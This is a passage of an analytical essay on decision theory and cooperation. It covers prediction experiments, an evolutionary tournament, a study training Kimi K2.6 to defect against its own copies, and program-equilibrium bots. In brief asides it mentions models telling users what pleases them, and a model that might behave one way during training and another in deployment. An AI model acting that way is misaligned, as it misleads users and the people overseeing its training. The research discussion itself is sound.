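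In *Better-than-chance Prediction of Cooperative Behaviour from First and Second Impressions*, Schniter and Shields asked online raters to guess the first move of 94 players in a repeated game. Each guess was based on a video of a few seconds, a photograph, the player's gender or only an identification number. The raters correctly identified 59.8% of the cooperators and 44.8% of the defectors. About three quarters of the players cooperated, so always guessing cooperation would have been more accurate. Seeing a player's face did not detectably improve guesses beyond knowing the player's gender. After the raters learned what each player had done in the first round, their guesses about the second improved in every condition.

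High stakes do not seem to make people easier to predict. In the last round of the British television show *Golden Balls*, two contestants talk briefly and then secretly choose to split the prize or steal it. If one steals, he takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025) studied 430 contestants who played for more than £13,000 on average. Almost all said they would split, but 46% stole. Viewers predicted the choices poorly, and telling them after each guess whether they were right did not help. An algorithm that used faces, voices and words, along with details such as age, did significantly better, and three out of four of its most confident predictions were correct.

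Whether such reading makes cooperation worthwhile depends on the stakes. Suppose the other person cooperates if and only if she expects cooperation. The table shows how accurate her predictions must be for cooperation to be the more profitable disposition.

| Situation | Payoffs | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| Soares's job interview | $100,000 job, $10 ridicule | just over 50% |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | $1,000,000 rescue, $1,000 fare | 50.03% |
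| *Golden Balls* | half the prize, all of it or nothing | 66.7% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma in four of the six pooled studies | 3, 2, 1 and 0, or the same pattern rescaled | 75% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the other two | 4, 2.25, 1.5 and 0 | 84% |

Someone who reads others correctly 60% of the time is not accurate enough to make cooperation the better choice in any game the psychologists used. In the 3-2-1-0 game, a cooperator facing this person expects 1.2 and a defector expects 1.8. The same accuracy would be more than enough to make an honest hitchhiker better off than a dishonest one. Frequency claims like the commenter's are therefore most plausible when one person can do another a great service for a modest return, and much less plausible when equals meet with similar sums at risk.

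More accurate predictors would widen the range of situations in which cooperating is the better choice. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) trained a lie-detection program that was right 67% of the time on a task where people were right 46% of the time. Most participants did not ask for its prediction, but those who did consistently relied on it when accusing others. That accuracy would greatly benefit honest hitchhikers, but cooperators would still earn less than defectors in the pooled experiments.

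Drivers' poor ability to read people does not favor anti-predictors, however. If ordinary and reversed drivers make errors equally often, the errors shrink the gain and the loss alike, as with Newcomb's predictor and the inverse predictor. The answer therefore still depends on how many reversed drivers there are.

### Reading a face and reading a decision

A driver may also judge correctly from a clue that, like the gene in Nozick's story, does not model anyone's reasoning. In that case, an FDT agent has no reason to pay. Bentham's Bulldog describes a predictor who looks at whether the agent once had a professor who two-boxed. FDT recommends taking both boxes however well this predicts the choice.

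People sometimes predict what others will do from traits such as gender, not from their decisions. The raters in Schniter and Shields's experiment expected 64% of women and 44% of men to cooperate, and women did cooperate more often. A driver who rescued women and left men in the desert would be right more often than chance, but she would not be responding to anybody's decision. This would be Bluecomb with gender in place of eye colour. She would rescue a woman who had decided to cheat and leave behind a man who had decided to pay.

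Other ways of reading people do respond to their decisions. Someone who plans to cheat may hesitate when promising to pay, and a driver who notices the hesitation has evidence of the plan. This is the kind of link that Soares requires. But because the plan causes the hesitation, causal decision theory can take the link into account too. A CDT agent who could settle beforehand that he would pay, and stick to it, would do so in order to look honest. Soares accepts that in his interview example, a CDT agent who knew what was coming would precommit to being bold. He also describes two unreliable acquaintances who blame bad luck for the jobs they lose, but says only that they would gain by *becoming* trustworthy, which a causal theorist could tell them too.

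The dispute is about cases where the agent can still change its mind after the reading without anyone ever finding out. The experiments provide little evidence about these cases because they measure whether people guess correctly, not what their guesses depend on.

### Predictors who exploit cooperative people

The commenter may also have underestimated how many people profit from others' good nature. Fraudsters, for example, look for trusting victims. Their case differs from Revenge because they usually exploit a readiness to pay before getting anything, while the hitchhiker's merit is that he pays afterwards. An honest person can be hard to fool. But trust and honesty sometimes go together. People who send false invoices make money from recipients who feel bound to settle their debts, so they have as good a motive to find such people as the driver has to find honest passengers.

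*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021), which is mainly about how learning programs behave around predictors, begins with another example, automated cars that drive cautiously. A trial in which other drivers could not tell whether a car was in its careful mode might show that caution is worth the lost time. Once the cars became common, people would learn that they rarely take risks and would cut in front of them, and there are reports of drivers doing so. Cars known to be careful would then take much longer to arrive and would lose some of the safety they had gained.

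Here other people predict a considerate disposition and punish it. This does not count against one-boxing, because in Bell and colleagues' comparison with Newcomb's problem, giving way corresponds to taking both boxes. On any given occasion the car does better by giving way, just as the two-boxer always gets the extra $1,000, but other drivers treat a car worse if its policy is to give way. An FDT agent at the wheel would drive more assertively for the same reason that it pays the driver in the desert.

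Blackmail has the same structure. Bentham's Bulldog describes a predictor who blackmails people for $100 only if they would give in, and concedes, in favor of rival theories, that it is better to be someone who would refuse. A predictor who targets people who would give in therefore rewards firm commitment, including a commitment to be uncooperative. The false invoice is a more awkward case for one-boxers, because the victim's readiness to pay is also what makes him a good passenger. He can avoid being cheated by checking whether he owes the money, which takes some time but does not require him to become dishonest.

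None of these sources measures how often people meet employers, drivers or lenders who reward honesty, or how often they meet people who exploit it. Bell and colleagues caution that most real situations are only partly Newcomblike. For example, most of what happens to an automated car depends on what it does at the time, and only a small part depends on what others expect of it.

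## Selection in an evolutionary tournament and in a language model's training

Besides counting honest drivers and fraudsters, we can estimate how common each kind of predictor will be by considering which kinds selection favours. Where agents compete, the kinds that do well spread. Suppose some agents help only partners they recognise as cooperative. They get help from each other that cheats do not get, so they leave more descendants or imitators. Eventually, most of the agents anyone meets are of this kind. Since these agents are predictors who reward cooperation, selection would have produced the predictors that one-boxers hope for.

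Two experiments test whether selection favours cooperators. Both used a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player can give up one unit to give the other player two. In one, a simulated tournament, agents that cooperated with their own kind took over the population. In the other, a language model trained against copies of itself learned to defect.

### Topper's tournament

Topper (2020) hoped in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* that evolution could settle some of the philosophical dispute about rationality. If agents willing to pay a driver or leave a box behind spread through a population, their spread directly shows the value of that willingness.

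In the first game, two cooperators get 7 each and two defectors get 4 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. Cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 3 and raises the partner's by 6. The population starts with equal numbers of Defectors, Cooperators and FDT agents. Defectors represent CDT agents, since CDT recommends defecting in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperators cooperate with everyone.

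Before each game, each player receives a signal of the other's type. It is right 90% of the time and names each of the two wrong types 5% of the time. An FDT agent assumes that any other FDT agent who sees the same signal will make the same choice. If the signal is "FDT", the partner will probably cooperate if the agent does, so the agent cooperates. If the signal is anything else, the partner's choice is probably unrelated to the agent's, so the agent defects. The table gives the resulting average payoffs.

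| Player | Against a Defector | Against a Cooperator | Against an FDT agent | Average in the first generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDT agent | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.70 | 6.8 |
| Defector | 4.00 | 10.00 | 4.30 | 6.1 |
| Cooperator | 1.00 | 7.00 | 1.30 | 3.1 |

Topper simulated 10,000 agents and paired them at random 100 times in each generation. The program then copied 1% of the agents, with high earners more likely to be copied, and removed 1%, with low earners more likely to be removed. It also changed 0.1% to a random type, to imitate mutation. FDT agents came to dominate the population, and they also did well in six further runs with randomly chosen payoffs.

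When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, the FDT agents always defected and spread no faster than the Defectors. They began to win when it was right about 65% of the time. An agent loses 3 by cooperating and gets back 6 if its partner also cooperates, so cooperating is worthwhile only if the partner cooperates more than half the time. Suppose the Cooperators have died out, the other two types are equally common, and the signal is right 60% of the time. A partner who looks like an FDT agent is then one 75% of the time. That partner must also have read the agent correctly, which happens 60% of the time, so the chance of cooperation is only 45%. With a 65% signal, the chance is just over 51%.

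FDT agents also outcompete Defectors only once they are common enough to start cooperating. In another test, Topper gave the Defectors a large majority at the start. Without mutation, the proportions stayed at about nine to one. With mutation, FDT agents slowly became more common, began cooperating when the two types were roughly equal in number, and then took over. Until they began cooperating, they behaved exactly like Defectors, so selection neither helped nor hurt them and only mutation made them more common. The payoffs imply a threshold near one half for a signal that is 65% accurate. With a 90% accurate signal, FDT agents should start cooperating when they make up about 6.5% of the population.

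### What the winners reward

Topper's FDT agents help agents that look like other FDT agents, rather than rewarding cooperation as such. A Cooperator always cooperates with them and gets 1.3 on average in return, while a Defector gets 4.3. Topper included the Cooperators partly to show that FDT agents do not simply cooperate with anyone friendly. To a Cooperator, an FDT agent is closer to an anti-predictor, because it detects a readiness to cooperate and takes advantage of it.

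The selection argument therefore has to be about conditional cooperators, who help those likely to help them back. An agent that expects to meet the winners of Topper's tournament should also cooperate conditionally rather than help everyone.

Topper left out EDT because it is unpopular and treats correlations as causes, as when an EDT agent avoids smoking if a gene causes both smoking and cancer. One critic objected that this left only CDT, an easy opponent. The objection is fair for the Prisoner's Dilemma, because an EDT agent who sees the "EDT" signal would take its own cooperation as evidence that similar agents also cooperate, and so would do what the FDT agent does. The tournament therefore supports any theory that connects the choices of similar agents.

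Topper's second game does separate FDT from EDT. It is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent, in which an EDT agent who sees the money takes both. The large prize was 10,000, the small one 1,000, and the predictor was right 99% of the time, so one-boxers average 9,910 and two-boxers 1,100. FDT agents took over within 200 generations, even when the population started with only CDT agents. When Topper chose the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT agents took over in three of six runs. The least accurate predictor in those three was right 68.9% of the time.

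But the predictor in this game doesn't evolve. It rewards one-boxers in every generation because Topper programmed it to, and nothing happens to it if it rewards them too much. An inverse predictor in its place would wipe out one-boxers about as fast. The second game thus assumes the kind of predictor whose frequency is in dispute. The Prisoner's Dilemma is better evidence because the agents there are each other's predictors.

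In the third game, players guess a number from 0 to 100 and try to come closest to two thirds of the average guess. With equal numbers of random guessers, CDT agents and FDT agents, the CDT agents guess 23.68 and the FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly two thirds of the average. The FDT share settled at about 78%. Topper concedes that the CDT agents' reasoning is "rather shallow", since they ignore what other CDT agents will guess. The game rewards accurate guessing, and no player can help or punish another, so it has little bearing on which predictors to expect.

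### Mimics and the cost of checking

Topper concludes that CDT agents are open to invasion and FDT agents are not. This is true of the types in the tournament, none of which can fake a signal. But a fourth type that gave off the same signals as an FDT agent and always defected would average 9.4 against FDT agents, while a real FDT agent averages 6.7 against them.

In a population of only FDT agents and mimics, the mimics earn 2.7 more per game while the FDT agents keep cooperating. Once mimics reached about 44% of the population, a partner who looked like an FDT agent would be too likely to cheat, so the FDT agents would stop cooperating and everyone would earn 4 per game. If FDT agents became more common again, they would resume cooperating and the mimics would regain their advantage. Withholding cooperation when mimics are common keeps the FDT agents from dying out, but most of the gains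 from cooperation are still lost.

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank studied the same difficulty in people and argued that emotions such as guilt can benefit those who have them. A person who would feel bad about cheating keeps promises even when they would gain by cheating, and others can often see this in the person's face and manner. Honest people can then seek each other out. The signs have to be hard to fake, or cheats would copy them.

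Checking for such signs also takes effort, and Frank pointed out that people check less carefully when cheats are rare. With Topper's payoffs, suppose that a perfect test of a partner's honesty lowers the tester's payoff by 0.6. A cooperator who tests gets 4 instead of 1 from a cheat, so testing is worthwhile only if more than 20% of partners are cheats. The population would hover around one cheat in five, because below that level nobody tests and cheats get 10 from every cooperator they meet, while above it everybody tests and cheats get only 4.

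*Evolution of Preferences* by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) treats the question more generally. In their model, players act on their preferences, but their evolutionary success depends only on their material payoffs. If players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, which in Topper's game means that both cooperate. If they can't, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by changing only their own choice. In Topper's game, that means both defect.

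A hidden cooperator receives help exactly as often as a hidden defector, but it also loses 3 each time it cooperates. Visible cooperators can avoid this disadvantage because others can direct help towards them. Cooperativeness might be harder to fake among programs that can read each other's code.

### Training Kimi K2.6 against its own copies

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making the high-scoring ones more likely. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a 2026 research note, describes the effects of using this method to train Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in one-shot games against copies of itself.

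Two cooperators got 1 point each, two defectors got 0, and a lone defector got 2 while the partner lost 1. This is Topper's game on a different scale, since multiplying each payoff by 3 and adding 4 gives Topper's table. In half of the prompts, the lone defector got 10 points instead of 2.

The experimenters wrote 32 prompts. In one, two market stalls chose whether to hold or slash their prices. In another, the model wrote a haiku, and the score depended on whether it mentioned a river. Each prompt told the model that the other player was another instance with the same weights and the same prompt. None contained words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "decision theory", but Kimi reliably recognised the situation. At each step, the model answered every prompt 16 times, and each set of 16 answers formed a group. Training converged after 70 steps.

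Early in training, Kimi's written reasoning about the market stalls went back and forth but ended with the conclusion that its copy would do whatever it did, so it should hold its price. At the last training step, the reasoning included the fact that the other stall was a copy but ended with the conclusion that Kimi's choice couldn't influence a simultaneous one, and Kimi cut its price sharply.

Training also changed Kimi's answers outside the games. The experimenters asked it for its favourite decision theory about 1,000 times before and after training, and it was 3.4 times as likely to choose CDT afterwards. On 130 questions from DTBench, a benchmark of attitudes to decision theory, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. Only 3 of those 24 questions were about Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies, and 7 involved a predictor. When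 asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a copy in a Prisoner's Dilemma, Kimi answered yes 0 times out of 20 before training and 18 times out of 20 afterwards.

Two stronger models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each chose a different theory, FDT, in 100 of 100 answers. One of the benchmark's developers took stronger models' leaning away from CDT as a sign that companies do not yet do much of the kind of training that would push models towards CDT. Another commenter suspected that models give answers likely to please the user, since people who bring up FDT tend to support it. The figures are evidence of which theory the models endorse, but not of how they would act when the stakes are real.

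### Why the scoring selects defection

The experimenters scored each answer by how many points it would earn, on average, against the other 15 answers in its group. Training then made answers that beat the group's average more probable and the rest less probable. In a group with 8 cooperative answers, a cooperative one meets 7 cooperators and 8 defectors and earns (7 − 8)/15, or about −0.07. A defecting answer meets 8 cooperators and 7 defectors and earns 16/15, or about 1.07. The group's average is 0.5, so training reinforces defection, although each answer would have earned 1 if all 16 had cooperated.

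| Cooperative answers out of 16 | Score of a cooperative answer | Score of a defecting answer | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 1.60 | 0.75 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −0.60 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 0 | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A defecting answer scores 1.13 points more than a cooperative one, whatever the mix of the two. The average score falls steadily as defection spreads, but training doesn't respond to that because it compares each answer only with others in the same group.

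Some commenters on the note blamed this subtraction of the average, and one compared the result to an algorithm that teaches a model to pull the wrong lever. The experimenters replied that raw scores would have the same effect. Defecting answers would still score higher than cooperative ones, so their probability would rise faster on average, and a model can't make both kinds of answer more likely at once. Subtracting the average mainly removes noise. The experimenters added that the trained model would do better than the original against any fixed opponent, and that it does worse only because its opponent changes along with it.

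The main difference from Topper's tournament is that, in training, a cooperative answer has no way to receive more cooperation than a defecting one. All 16 answers come from the same model, with the same disposition, so they face the same mixture of partners. Kimi's cooperative answers were in the same position as the hidden cooperators in Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's model.

This also weakens the argument that copies should cooperate because they are bound to choose alike. A model that picks its answers partly at random has the same probability of cooperating as its copy, but the two may still choose differently. According to the experimenters, EDT's advice then depends on how uncertain the model is about that probability. If it treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely, finding that it cooperates raises its estimate for the copy to two thirds, and finding that it defects lowers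 the estimate to one third. Cooperating then has an expected score of 2 × 2/3 − 1, or one third of a point, and defecting has an expected score of two thirds, so EDT recommends defecting. If the model is unsure only whether it always cooperates or always defects, EDT recommends cooperating.

In the prompts with a prize of 10, even identical copies have a reason to defect sometimes. If both cooperate with the same probability, they earn most when that probability is 9/16, which gives each about 2.5 points on average, compared with 1 for always cooperating and 0 for always defecting.

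### Policies that learners can settle on

Bell and colleagues had already proved a related result for value-based learners, which estimate how much reward each action brings and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate. If such a learner keeps exploring and its estimates become accurate, it can settle only on ratifiable policies. A policy is ratifiable if each action it takes is the best available, given how the environment has already responded to that policy.

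In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 with probability *q*, where *q* is also the probability that the agent takes one box. For any *q*, one-boxing earns 10*q* on average and two-boxing earns 10*q* + 5, so the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes. That policy earns 5 a round, whereas always taking one box would earn 10.

When an agent plays against a copy with the same policy, that policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to follow it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only defection is ratifiable. But in one of Bell and colleagues' examples, two copies get 2 each if both choose *a*, 1 each if both choose *b* and nothing if they differ. Always choosing *a* and always choosing *b* are both ratifiable, so a learner can settle on the best outcome or the worse one. In some other games, a learner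 never settles on any policy.

The theorem depends on the learner continuing to explore. A learner that stops trying the alternative can keep one-boxing indefinitely, because it never finds out that two-boxing would bring 5 more. The proof also doesn't cover the method used on Kimi, which adjusts the probabilities of answers directly. Bell and colleagues left such methods to later work.

A commenter on the Kimi note extended the reasoning to them with a small example. Suppose a model one-boxes with probability *q* and its reward is 10*q*, minus 1 if it takes one box. Every answer in a batch has the same *q*, so one-boxing answers score 1 less than two-boxing answers, and training makes them rarer. As *q* falls from 1 to 0, the average reward falls from 9 to 0.

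### Training that would favour cooperation

Bell and colleagues contrast their learners, which assign values to actions, with learners in earlier studies, which assign values to whole policies and usually settle on the one with the highest expected reward. A learner that values policies would compare always one-boxing, worth 10, with always two-boxing, worth 5. Evolution in Topper's tournament works similarly, because each agent keeps one disposition for life and the program counts everything it earned.

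Commenters on the Kimi note suggested ways to bring this into training. One is to make small random changes to the model's weights, let each altered version play against exact copies of itself, and keep the highest-scoring versions. Versions that cooperate more would then meet more cooperative partners. A commenter on a blog post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that copies that share both their weights and their random choices would always act alike, so training would reward cooperation, but added that models aren't usually trained this way.

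Another commenter suggested letting populations compete. Suppose there are many large groups of agents, half of them with 75% cooperators and half with 25%. A cooperator's partners then cooperate 62.5% of the time and a defector's 37.5%. With Kimi's basic payoffs, cooperators earn 0.25 and defectors earn 0.75, so defection spreads even though the more cooperative groups earn more on average. If the groups instead have 90% and 10% cooperators, cooperators earn 0.64 and defectors 0.36, so cooperation spreads. Selection between groups can overcome selection within them, but only if the groups differ greatly in their share of cooperators.

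Scoring each answer in training by the two players' combined points is simpler. Cooperating then adds 1 to the total whatever the other player does, so even CDT recommends it. The experimenters think companies probably already score answers this way when they train models to work with copies of themselves as subagents.

The source of the reward may matter too. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) considers agents whose overseer rewards them according to the overseer's beliefs about the world. In an example from a commenter on the Kimi note, an evaluator who sees an agent take one box may expect the million to be inside and reward the agent for it. That would reinforce one-boxing, whereas a reward based on the money received would reinforce two-boxing.

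The Kimi experimenters designed their experiment to make the effect easy to observe, and they think companies are very unlikely to train models in games that closely copy the Prisoner's Dilemma. Similar pressures may arise whenever several models train together. There may be much more of that training than there was in the experiment, but its push towards CDT may also be weaker and noisier, and companies might easily override it by training directly for the attitudes they want. The experimenters have no good estimate of the size of the effect in commercial models.

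A trained habit also may not carry over to new situations. The commenter under the Redwood Research post suggested that a model aware of its training could keep a theory like FDT and still defect during training, because its choices there are no evidence about the other player's. In deployment its choices might be such evidence, and the same model would then cooperate.

### Which predictors survive

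It matters who bears the loss from giving the reward. Suppose that an agent in Topper's tournament cooperated with partners who look like Defectors and defected against everyone else, the reverse of what one-boxers hope for. With a signal that is 90% accurate, it would average 1.3 against a Defector, while another Defector would average 4. It would give up 3 nearly every time to help agents who never cooperate in return. Competition removes such agents, for the same reason that there are no drivers who rescue only people they expect to cheat them.

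Competition does not remove exploiters, which benefit from cooperative partners without cooperating in return. Mimics do well wherever others trust the signals they copy, and FDT agents also profit from Cooperators. A population shaped by selection is therefore likely to contain both agents that reward conditional cooperation and agents that exploit it. The balance depends mainly on how hard the signals are to fake and how easily others can check them.

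Training like Kimi's would change the balance differently. An agent that has learned to defect against everybody treats one-boxers and two-boxers alike, so it counts as neither a predictor nor an anti-predictor. If many future agents learn this way, there will be fewer predictors that reward cooperation, but not more that punish it. Fewer exploiters would then be enough to make cooperation a losing policy.

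None of this applies to Omega and Nomega, who do not live on what they earn, so selection cannot make either of them rarer.

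## Programs that can read each other's code

Drivers judge hitchhikers by their faces, and Topper's agents rely on signals that a mimic could fake. An artificial agent can offer better evidence of what it will do, because others can copy it, inspect its code, or run it on a problem before it faces that problem for real. People who expect Newcomb-like prediction to become normal usually have such agents in mind. One commenter on the forum post *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* recalled seeing Newcomb's problem as a contrived way to punish CDT until they thought about AIs that could accurately simulate a person. Another thought that people already face such prediction, though it is much less accurate, and that some predictors might come close to Omega.

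Artificial agents are easy to copy and inspect, which is a good reason to expect more predictors, but it doesn't settle whether those predictors will reward cooperation. The clearest place to study that question is program games, in which each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code and then makes a move. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this exchange of code analogous to Newcomb's problem.

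The examples below use the payoffs from Kimi's training. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays the same.

### Cooperating with exact copies

Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this kind of equilibrium in 2004 with a program that compares the other player's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. Two copies earn 1 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched earns at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch. Howard and McAfee had described programs like this in the 1980s, and Barasz and colleagues call them CliqueBots.

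CliqueBot makes cooperation stable in a game played only once, and no opponent can exploit it, but it cooperates with almost no other programs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* points out that the 2016 paper's version of CliqueBot defects against a copy of itself with one irrelevant change, such as an added comment. If two communities wrote slightly different CliqueBots, the programs would always defect against each other. A programmer could add a list of approved partners, but would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

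CliqueBot also rewards likeness instead of cooperation, as Topper's FDT agents did. It defects against a program that cooperates with everyone.

### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that bases its choice on what the other program does. Their FairBot searches for a proof, from the axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Arithmetic can express statements about programs because logicians can encode programs as numbers. If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

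It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet, since each cooperates only on proof that the other will. Both cooperating and both defecting look consistent. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, decides the matter. It holds that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the system can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate":

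1. Suppose that a proof of the statement exists.
2. Each FairBot then finds a proof that the other cooperates, so each cooperates, and the statement is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 are themselves a proof that the statement is true if it is provable.
4. By Löb's theorem, the statement is provable. Both searches succeed, and both FairBots cooperate.

The result survives changes that would defeat CliqueBot. FairBots in different programming languages cooperate, and so do many pairs that start from different axioms.

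FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, and so gives up 1 that it could safely have gained by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating only if it can also prove, from slightly stronger axioms, that the other program *defects* against DefectBot, which always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but exploits CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting CooperateBot with a joke about the common cold. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital but doesn't, so it acts like a CooperateBot, yet nobody feels obliged to repay it by infecting friends.

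PrudentBot's second condition concerns how the other program treats a third party. Barasz and colleagues prove that programs of this kind need some such condition. A program that considers only how others treat *it*, and that cooperates with FairBot, must also cooperate with CooperateBot, because it can prove the same thing about both. Like the inverse predictor and Nomega, PrudentBot therefore rewards others for their conduct in a different game. It does this for its own gain, earning 2 from CooperateBot instead of 1.

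TrollBot, a program described by Barasz and colleagues, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. It therefore rewards CooperateBot and defects against FairBot and PrudentBot. Anyone can write a program that punishes any feature of another program's code. This matters most for traps built to target one decision procedure. Barasz and colleagues do not expect programs like TrollBot to arise naturally, but they leave open whether their reasoning can be made formal.

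A real program can't search for proofs forever. Critch, Dennis and Russell showed in 2022 that two programs that look only for proofs up to a fixed length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, then worked out what happens when one such program, DupocBot, plays a program called CupodBot. DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof that the other program cooperates, while CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns either program into the other, so they must make opposite moves against each other. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so whatever the limit, it defects while CupodBot cooperates, and DupocBot gets the better payoff.

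Proof search has worse problems in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in an open 2013 tournament where programs received each other's source code, the top three entries ignored it and played at random. Proofs about a large neural network may be impossible to find.

### Simulating and stopping

Running the other program is easier than proving things about it, but if two programs each begin by simulating the other, neither ever finishes. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this by cooperating with a small probability ε and otherwise simulating the other program and copying its move. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) explains why this works. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates without simulating anything. The program that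 started that simulation copies its move, and so on back to the two original programs. If ε is 5%, the chain has 19 simulations on average.

Against DefectBot, the program still cooperates 5% of the time, so it loses 0.05 on average and DefectBot gains 0.10. If the other player cooperates with probability *p*, that player's average payoff is 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*. The other player therefore does best by always cooperating whenever ε is below one half. At ε = 5%, it earns 1 by cooperating and 0.10 by defecting.

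This program treats two programs alike if they act alike, without having to analyze how they work. It fails with three or more players, because a program that simulates two others starts nearly two new simulations for each one already running, so the number grows exponentially. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program reads from the sequence how deep its simulations should go, then passes on a shortened sequence, so every simulation is closer to the end than the one that started it.

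Without shared random numbers, simulation cannot support every outcome that Tennenholtz's method can. In one example, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each by cooperating. A pirate who defects three times out of four can average more than 10 no matter how the others respond, because the others do not reliably notice the same defections and so cannot coordinate punishment.

### Lopsided bargains

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for program games. It covers any outcome that the players could produce by choosing their moves independently, with some probability for each move. Such an outcome can occur in a program equilibrium if and only if each player gets at least the payoff that the others could hold that player down to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that payoff is 0, since a player who always defects never gets less.

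Mutual cooperation clears the floor, but so do many unequal outcomes. Suppose one player submits a program that cooperates 55% of the time with a partner that always cooperates with it, and always defects against everyone else. Its average payoff with a willing partner is

0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.45,

and the partner's is

0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × (−1) = 0.10.

Refusing earns the partner 0, so accepting is better. The partner's program also has to be conditional, for example by defecting unless it sees exactly this 55% program. Otherwise the first player could switch to always defecting and earn 2.

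In general, a program that cooperates with probability *x* earns 2 − *x* and leaves the other player 2*x* − 1, so its owner can ask for any deal in which *x* is at least one half. These bargains also don't depend on checking whether two programs are exact copies, which is a fragile test. Cooper and colleagues prove that their simulating programs can support every outcome above the floor in games, such as this Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player's move adds a fixed amount to each payoff.

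Readable code makes commitments credible, even when they are incompatible. If both players submit the 55% program, each program detects that the other does not always cooperate, and both players get 0.

The 55% program counts as rewarding cooperation under the inequality that compares predictors with anti-predictors, but only barely, since it gives the agent 0.10 in return for something worth 1.45 to the program's owner. A cooperative agent is in a worse position if the other player reads its code *before* writing a program. That player could then offer 55% cooperation to an agent that accepts any payoff above 0, and full cooperation to an agent that accepts only equal treatment. The first agent would get 0.10 and the second 1. Like the blackmailer who targets people who would give in, this player punishes agents for being willing to accept bad terms.

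An agent can protect itself without refusing every unequal offer. If it submits an accepting program 68% of the time and a refusing one otherwise, someone who makes the 55% offer earns an average of 0.68 × 1.45, or about 0.99, which is less than the 1 they would get from an equal bargain. The agent loses about 0.03 whenever someone makes the offer anyway.

### Paying for a simulation

Predicting someone takes effort, so a player may have to decide whether to do it. Vojtěch Kovařík, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied this choice in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023). Two small games show how prediction can help both players or hurt both.

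A trust game from Cooper and colleagues illustrates the benefit. Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 then either returns $4 and keeps $2, or returns $2 and keeps $4. Player 2 would earn more by returning $2, so player 1 keeps the $3 and player 2 gets nothing.

If player 1 can pay 10 cents to simulate player 2 and learn the move in advance, there is a new equilibrium in which player 1 simulates half the time and otherwise sends the money without checking. Player 2 returns the larger sum 90% of the time. Player 1 then expects $3.80 and player 2 expects $2, so both gain. If a simulation costs more than 50 cents, player 1 has no reason to buy one and keeps the money. This can also happen at 10 cents, because a player 1 who is sure that player 2 is greedy would not pay to confirm it.

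Simulation can leave both players worse off. For example, a merchant can stay at home or carry goods along one of two roads, and a raider chooses one road to wait on. If the raider guesses correctly, he takes goods worth 6. Otherwise, the merchant sells them for 6. If the merchant stays at home, each gets 1. Without simulation, the merchant picks a road at random and both average 3. If the raider can simulate the merchant for free to learn the road, the merchant stays at home and both get 1. If a simulation costs 0.3, the merchant travels one time in ten, and the raider averages 1.2 and the merchant 1. Both would be better off if it cost 3 or more, because the raider would never buy one.

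The ability to simulate another player helps honest people in the trust game, but it also keeps the merchant from travelling. The effect depends on how the simulator uses the result.

### Language models as readers

Language models can read code without proving anything about it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), models read the source code of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner who always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 87.6% of the time, and 84.2% of the time after the experimenters replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Programs that made random choices were harder to judge. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

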